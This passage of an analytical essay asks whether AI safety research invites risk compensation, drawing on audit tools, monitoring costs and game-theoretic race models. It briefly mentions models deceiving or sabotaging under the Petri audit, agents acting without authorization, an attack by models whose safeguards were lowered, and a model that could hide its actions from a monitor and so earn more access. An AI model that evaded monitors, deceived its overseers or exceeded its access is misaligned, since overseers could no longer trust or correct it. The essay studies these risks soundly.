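The policy analyst Will Rinehart takes a more favourable view of commercial pressure, arguing in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that competition to release better models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour from another model in realistic conversations. A separate model scores the results. Misalignment scores fell substantially at Anthropic during 2025, and Google and OpenAI also made progress.

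Developers have a commercial reason to want better-behaved models, since few customers would pay for an agent that deceives them. But the Petri scores don't show that competition caused the improvement, and Rinehart says that xAI, which faces the same competition, is "a different story altogether." Developers also use the scores as a target in their alignment work, so a model could improve on the kinds of conversation that Petri tests and still behave badly during a task that lasts for days.

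Rinehart wrote in April 2026, before OpenAI reported the summer's failures, and he warned that the trend might not continue as models became more capable. The July attack shows that more serious harm can occur even when models misbehave less often in tests. It doesn't prove that alignment got worse, because the models' safeguards had been lowered and earlier models might have been unable to carry out the same attack. Heavier use can also increase total harm, even if each failure does no more harm than before. If a new model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000 instead of one in 100, but companies give it 20 times as many tasks, the number of failures doubles.

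Competition can improve alignment and also lead to risk compensation. If customers want reliable agents, developers will pay for alignment research. As the agents become more reliable, customers and developers may give them longer tasks and more access. Whether total harm falls depends on how much more work the agents get.

Some people worry that safety research could help the least careful developers. Without regulation, careful developers adopt new safeguards, which take computing power and delay releases, while careless developers ignore them and move ahead. The careless developers' more capable models then attract investment and speed up further research, widening their lead. This differs from risk compensation because the careful developers keep their safety gains, and the overall danger rises because careless developers lead the field.

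OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which suggests that safeguards can be expensive. If running those models took half of a company's computing, the total would rise by about 10 percent. A disadvantage that small might not decide which company leads, whereas an open-ended pause might. The argument also depends on careless companies saving time by skipping safeguards, but an agent that breaks out and attacks a customer could delay its developer longer than monitoring would. So far, the argument supports regulation that requires safeguards from all developers more than it supports doing less safety research.

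The reader who questioned Trammell's example also pointed out that much safety research helps developers estimate how dangerous a system is, a benefit that the simplest version of his model leaves out. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and five companies would each release it if they thought the chance was below 5 percent. If their estimates range from 2 to 40 percent, the most optimistic company releases it. If research narrows the range to between 15 and 25 percent, none of them does. Such research can reduce risk even if better safeguards would lead companies to take more risk.

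Some kinds of safety research are probably less likely than others to backfire by encouraging developers to take more risk. Tests that reveal hidden dangers tend to make overconfident developers more cautious. Making existing products safer gives a company little reason to take more risk if it would have sold them anyway. Developers are more likely to offset the benefits of a safeguard that removes their main reason for holding back a much more powerful system. Work on such a safeguard may still be essential, because someone may eventually release the system whether or not the safeguard exists.

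### Obstacles to applying the other cases

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, whereas the study of Californian safety inspections covered hundreds of workplaces. Suppose three of six developers adopted a safeguard and those three then released the three most powerful models. If the safeguard had no effect, this would still happen by chance one time in 20. Developers also watch each other closely, so the three without the safeguard might change their plans in response to the others, which would bias the comparison.

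Most of the measurements come from the companies themselves. OpenAI chose the situations it replayed to test its monitor and judged whether the missed actions were serious. The results may still be right, and the company has disclosed embarrassing failures. For example, it told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. But a company under pressure to release a model has an incentive to believe its safeguards work, as NASA's managers did when they had a schedule to keep.

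The product also changes with each release. Air traffic authorities could compare vertical separations of 2,000 and 1,000 feet because the planes stayed much the same. When OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, it changed the model's abilities, training and safeguards, as well as who could use which features, all within a few weeks. If misuse rose or fell afterward, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

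Developers and regulators also have no agreed estimate of risk comparable to a reactor's core-damage frequency. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes what a model can do, and the company based its decision to release Astra on its judgment that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. Neither includes a probability. A company can say that both capability and safety have increased, but without a probability nobody can calculate whether the added capability raised risk by as much as the safety improvements lowered it.

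The worst harms from AI may come without smaller ones first. Road crashes are frequent enough for researchers to notice when the risk changes, but if every new AI model had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a company would still have about a 35 percent chance of releasing ten without one. Failures such as the Hugging Face attack do give earlier warnings, but mainly about models that get caught. A model that could hide its actions from a monitor would have a clean record, which might lead the company to give it more access.

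AI developers could measure how well a safeguard works more easily than the other organizations could. They can log most of what their agents do and much of the reasoning the agents write down, whereas an oil company can't record every thought a drilling crew has about a pressure reading. AI developers can also run the same model with and without a safeguard thousands of times in a simulation. To learn whether managers took more risk because of the safeguard, researchers would also need the emails, meeting notes and draft release plans in which people discussed what to do next.

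## States competing to build advanced AI

Governments rarely release the emails and draft plans that would show why they sped up or slowed down a military programme. Claims about states competing over AI therefore rest mostly on mathematical models, plus one recent experiment on individuals. Unlike Trammell's single firm, the states in these models face a rival who may win if they hold back.

### Two states and a shared disaster

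*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper from the research group GovAI, models two states racing to deploy a powerful new technology. The first to succeed gains a decisive advantage over the other. A failure by either can cause a disaster that harms both, such as an accidental nuclear war.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology, and each can see the other's level. In every round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. The weaker version is less likely to win but also less likely to cause a disaster. After each round, either state may move up a level by chance. At the top level the technology is perfectly safe and always works, so a state that gets there alone wins, but a state that waits risks the rival winning first.

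In the model, a state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures enmity. If *e* is 0.3, the state considers losing 30 percent as bad as the disaster. The model leaves out governments that would prefer the disaster to losing.

### Why safer technology can raise the total risk

Suppose the two states are tied at the middle level. Each time a state tries the weaker version, it has a 45 percent chance of winning and a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The other 50 percent of the time, nothing happens. With the strongest version, nothing happens only 5 percent of the time. Each state has a 25 percent chance per round of reaching the top level.

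If both states use the weaker version, the race ends in disaster about 9 percent of the time, and each state loses about 46 percent of the time. With *e* at 0.3, the expected harm to each is about 0.22. A state that switches to the strongest version gets the first chance to win, because the more powerful version acts first in the model. Its expected harm is then roughly the chance of an accident plus 0.01. Both states will therefore switch if the accident chance is below about 21 percent. With *e* at 0.6, losing is worse, and both switch if the accident chance is below about 34 percent.

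The table shows the chance that the whole race ends in disaster, calculated from the model's rules with these numbers.

| Accident chance of the strongest version | Total risk, *e* = 0.3 | Total risk, *e* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 9% |
| 30% | 9% | 32% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

At the lower level of enmity, research that cuts the accident chance from 30 to 20 percent raises the total risk from 9 to 21 percent, because both states start using the strongest version, which they had avoided. Further research lowers the total risk, but it stays above 9 percent until the accident chance falls to about 8 percent. At the higher level of enmity, both states were already using the strongest version when the accident chance was 30 percent, so the same research cuts the total risk from 32 to 21 percent.

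In this model, greater enmity between states never makes the race safer, but safety research starts to help sooner because bitter rivals have less restraint to give up. Safety research on the weaker version of the AI is less likely to backfire, because it gives states a better alternative to the strongest version.

The jump in the table is sudden partly because there are only a few versions to choose from. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web app for a related model by Trager and others, explains that a safety improvement can also raise total risk in that model, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The group calls this outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice" and considers a partial or even complete loss of the safety gain more plausible. It also finds that safety improvements always help if developers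 have already reached the highest performance they can practically achieve, much as they do for Trammell's firm with a limit on output.

A state's position in the race also affects how much risk it takes. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state slightly behind a bitter rival may deploy a system it barely understands, because that is its best chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a system it understands better, and the shared risk falls. A state that is far behind, or that would not much mind losing, tends to wait. A safety discovery could therefore affect the leader and the state behind it differently, even if both learn of it at the same time.

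### What rivals know and what computing costs

Stafford and colleagues assume that each state knows how advanced the other is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager drop that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) and find that information about a rival can raise or lower risk. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to get ahead when they learn they are close.

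Suppose two states racing to build AI run a 10 percent risk of disaster when neither knows the other's capability. If both reveal it, half of all such pairs turn out to be far apart and run a 2 percent risk, while the other half are close and run a 15 percent risk. The average risk falls to 8.5 percent. If the close pairs ran a 25 percent risk instead, the average would rise to 13.5 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities usually lowers risk, except when a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. A race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may be such a case if the first to build it gains a lasting advantage.

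A state or company can use computing power to make its AI systems safer or to make them perform better. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when computing power gets cheaper. In the model, competitors buy more of it and may do more safety research, but their systems also become more powerful and harder to make safe.

Suppose that quadrupling the computing used for performance doubles performance, and that quadrupling the computing used for safety doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster if performance stays the same. A developer starts with odds of 9 to 1, a 10 percent risk of disaster, and quadruples both amounts of computing. If doubling performance divides the odds by four, they fall to 4.5 to 1 overall and the risk rises to 18 percent. If doubling performance divides the odds by only 1.4, the risk falls to about 7 percent.

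The first result isn't an example of risk compensation, because cheap computing is not a safeguard. But it shows that a country could spend much more on safety research and still become more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one competitor can make disaster very unlikely, because that competitor can win without neglecting safety. A small subsidy may only make the race closer, so helping the competitor that is slightly more worried about safety can increase the danger.

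### Racing or waiting for safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how fast two rivals develop AI when safety research advances at its own pace. The rivals are profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, there is no danger as long as the most capable system stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both rivals face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Each can race at full speed, stop, or go at any speed in between. Fudenberg and Koh use the term "pacing" for developing AI at the same speed as safety research.

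Suppose developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 percent. If safety research advances at half of full speed, profits grow about 10 percentage points a year faster when both firms race than when both slow to that speed, so a disaster risk of 9 percent a year isn't enough to make them slow down. If safety research advances at four-fifths of full speed, racing adds only 4 points, and slowing to match it becomes the better choice for both.

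| Speed of safety research | Yearly disaster risk beyond the safe level | Strategies that can last |
|---|---|---|
| Half of full speed | 9% | Racing |
| Four-fifths of full speed | 9% | Pacing |
| Four-fifths of full speed | 6% | Either |
| Four-fifths of full speed | 3% | Racing |

Faster safety research therefore encourages restraint, but making it less dangerous to get ahead of that research weakens restraint. In the third row, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone if the other is determined to race.

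Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can develop a model internally for a year before anyone sees it can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Their result supports letting outside evaluators see unreleased models. It is in tension with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that information can make close rivals more reckless, though the information is different. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states learn how capable a rival is before deciding how much risk to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has broken a pattern of restraint.

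Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two reasons companies race: there is a prize for arriving first, and each company bears only part of the danger it creates. In his main example, three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. A rule that set one research effort for all three would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

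The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed are assumptions from a published scenario, and Gan adjusted the strength of the competition until companies in the model chose that speed, so the result is an illustration rather than a forecast. In the model, removing the competition for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk. Competition accounts for 65 percent of the gap when the two possible orders of removal are averaged, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Competition may therefore keep rivals moving fast even when they are frightened, which leaves less restraint for a safety breakthrough to undo.

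### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

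The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player's chance rose in proportion to how often they chose Unsafe, so someone in the 60 percent group who did so half the time faced a 30 percent chance. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward.

The 60 and 90 percent groups chose Unsafe almost equally often, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. Players in the 10 percent group seem to have chosen Unsafe more often, but in the later rounds the difference was not statistically significant. Answers on a separate test of willingness to take risks didn't predict Unsafe choices.

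This is the closest any of the race studies comes to testing compensation, because the groups differed only in how dangerous the same action was. There was no sign of an offset between the 90 and 60 percent groups. One possible reason is that people often chose Unsafe even at 90 percent, so they had less caution to give up.

The rival's behavior mattered more. In the fullest analysis, for a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent.

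The evidence on falling behind, the effect the paper is named for, is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. If a player who was level had an even chance of choosing Unsafe, the chance would be about 57 percent for a player one step behind and 43 percent for a player one step ahead. This estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that being ahead slightly raised the odds instead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the patterns.

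An experiment like this can show that a race alone, without ideology or a history of conflict, can make people copy a rival's risky choice, but not how often governments do so. In the experiment, the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas people fear that losing control of AI would be a disaster for everyone. Players also saw exactly what their rival had done, which governments often can't. States decide through advisers and committees, and the earlier experiments on groups and elites give mixed evidence on whether that makes their decisions more careful.

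### Would a breakthrough in alignment weaken restraint?

Suppose the United States and China are both holding back on AI development because each fears that the most powerful systems would escape human control. If researchers then announced a method that seemed to make such systems reliably do what their developers intend, the two governments might speed up.

The models suggest that states might respond to a safety method by taking more risk than it justifies. In the first example, with *e* at 0.3, both states avoid the strongest version when its accident chance is 30 percent, and the total risk is 9 percent. If they believe that a breakthrough has cut the accident chance to 20 percent, they deploy it. The total risk is then 21 percent if they are right, and 32 percent if the accident chance is still 30 percent.

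False confidence is also dangerous in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a breakthrough raises the safe level, rivals that are pacing race up to the new level, then slow down again. They use up the extra margin but end up in no more danger than before. If the breakthrough is an illusion, they stop at a level that only looks safe. With a disaster risk of 9 percent a year, they would have a 59 percent chance of disaster within ten years if they never noticed the mistake.

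A breakthrough in controlling AI could also make rivals more afraid of losing the race. As long as nobody can control a superintelligence, winning may be as bad as losing. Once leaders think the winner would stay in control, victory becomes more attractive and a rival's victory more frightening. In Stafford and colleagues' terms, enmity might rise as the perceived chance of an accident falls, and both changes push states towards deploying the strongest version of their AI. This is still theory, since no one has observed it between states.

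Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that apparent success in aligning AI could slowly make governments, companies and the public complacent. They compare this to nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will always work. If confidence grew merely because nothing had gone wrong, this would be drift rather than risk compensation. The comparison is plausible but doesn't show that complacency made any particular government take more risk.

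The Manhattan Project is a historical parallel, in which a government went ahead with something potentially catastrophic after scientists had largely reassured themselves. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Later work showed that his calculations were flawed, and the United States tested the bomb in 1945, although Stafford and colleagues recount that some worry remained. The reassurance was correct, however, and it's unclear whether the government would have stopped without it.

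There are also good reasons to think a breakthrough would help. If it were large enough, the remaining danger would be small even if both states deployed everything they had. In the first example, an accident chance of 6 percent brings the total risk below its original level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, states show more restraint if the breakthrough makes safety research permanently faster, rather than just making mistakes less deadly, because a shorter wait is easier to accept.

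Fear of losing control of AI may also be doing little to slow the two states. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. A leader who never had that fear won't speed up on learning that AI has become easier to control.

On balance, the worry is about a fairly specific case, in which two governments are holding back and both mistake a modest or uncertain safety advance for a solution. Being honest about the advance's failures when announcing it would matter more there than in almost any other case. Withholding the advance would be hard to justify from these models alone, because they don't show whether real governments are on the side of the threshold where safety research backfires.

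### What the governments have said

American officials have cited rivalry as a reason to develop AI quickly. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent people at most mental tasks. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump as declaring in September 2026 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China and will keep leading. His administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning. None of these officials claimed in these statements that AI has become safe enough to develop faster, so the statements aren't evidence of risk compensation.

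The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to several layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI, and he predicts that it won't slow the race because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. If officials later cite successful audits as a reason to allow faster development, that would be much better evidence of risk compensation than anything available now.

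Evidence about China is more limited. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the reason might be that China's leaders have other priorities or doubt that superintelligence is near, rather than a shared fear of losing control. In that case, a breakthrough in alignment would not directly affect their pace.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made the clearest statement linking pace to safety. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 he called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. This implies that development could speed up again once they had. But Amodei doesn't speak for a government, and although developers have resumed work after fixing safeguards, this doesn't show that they went faster than they had originally planned.

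### Why the models may not fit real states

In Stafford and colleagues' model, states build the technology themselves, whereas in the United States private companies build the most advanced AI. The government can encourage or restrict these companies, but it doesn't choose their individual training runs. A safety discovery might lead companies to speed up without any change in government policy, or lead the government to relax a rule that companies were already ignoring.

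The models also assume that rivals agree on the risk. But one government might believe an alignment method works while the other suspects a trick or a mistake. The doubtful government might slow down, or it might rush to deploy first because it expects the other to become less cautious. Such disagreements are more likely with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often unreliable.

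There are even fewer states to study than companies. With only two leading AI powers, researchers cannot run a controlled experiment on how states respond to a safety breakthrough. If both powers sped up AI development after a breakthrough, the cause might be the breakthrough, a crisis over Taiwan or a new president.

Researchers could still test part of the argument before a real breakthrough comes. They could change the race experiment so that one player's accident ruins both, and use teams of officials instead of individuals. Midway through, they could tell some pairs of teams that the Unsafe option has become less dangerous. The announcement would be true for some of those pairs and would exaggerate the improvement for others, and participants would be warned beforehand that announcements might be wrong. The experiment would show whether teams become less cautious in proportion to the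 improvement, and whether they become cautious again after learning that the announcement was too optimistic.
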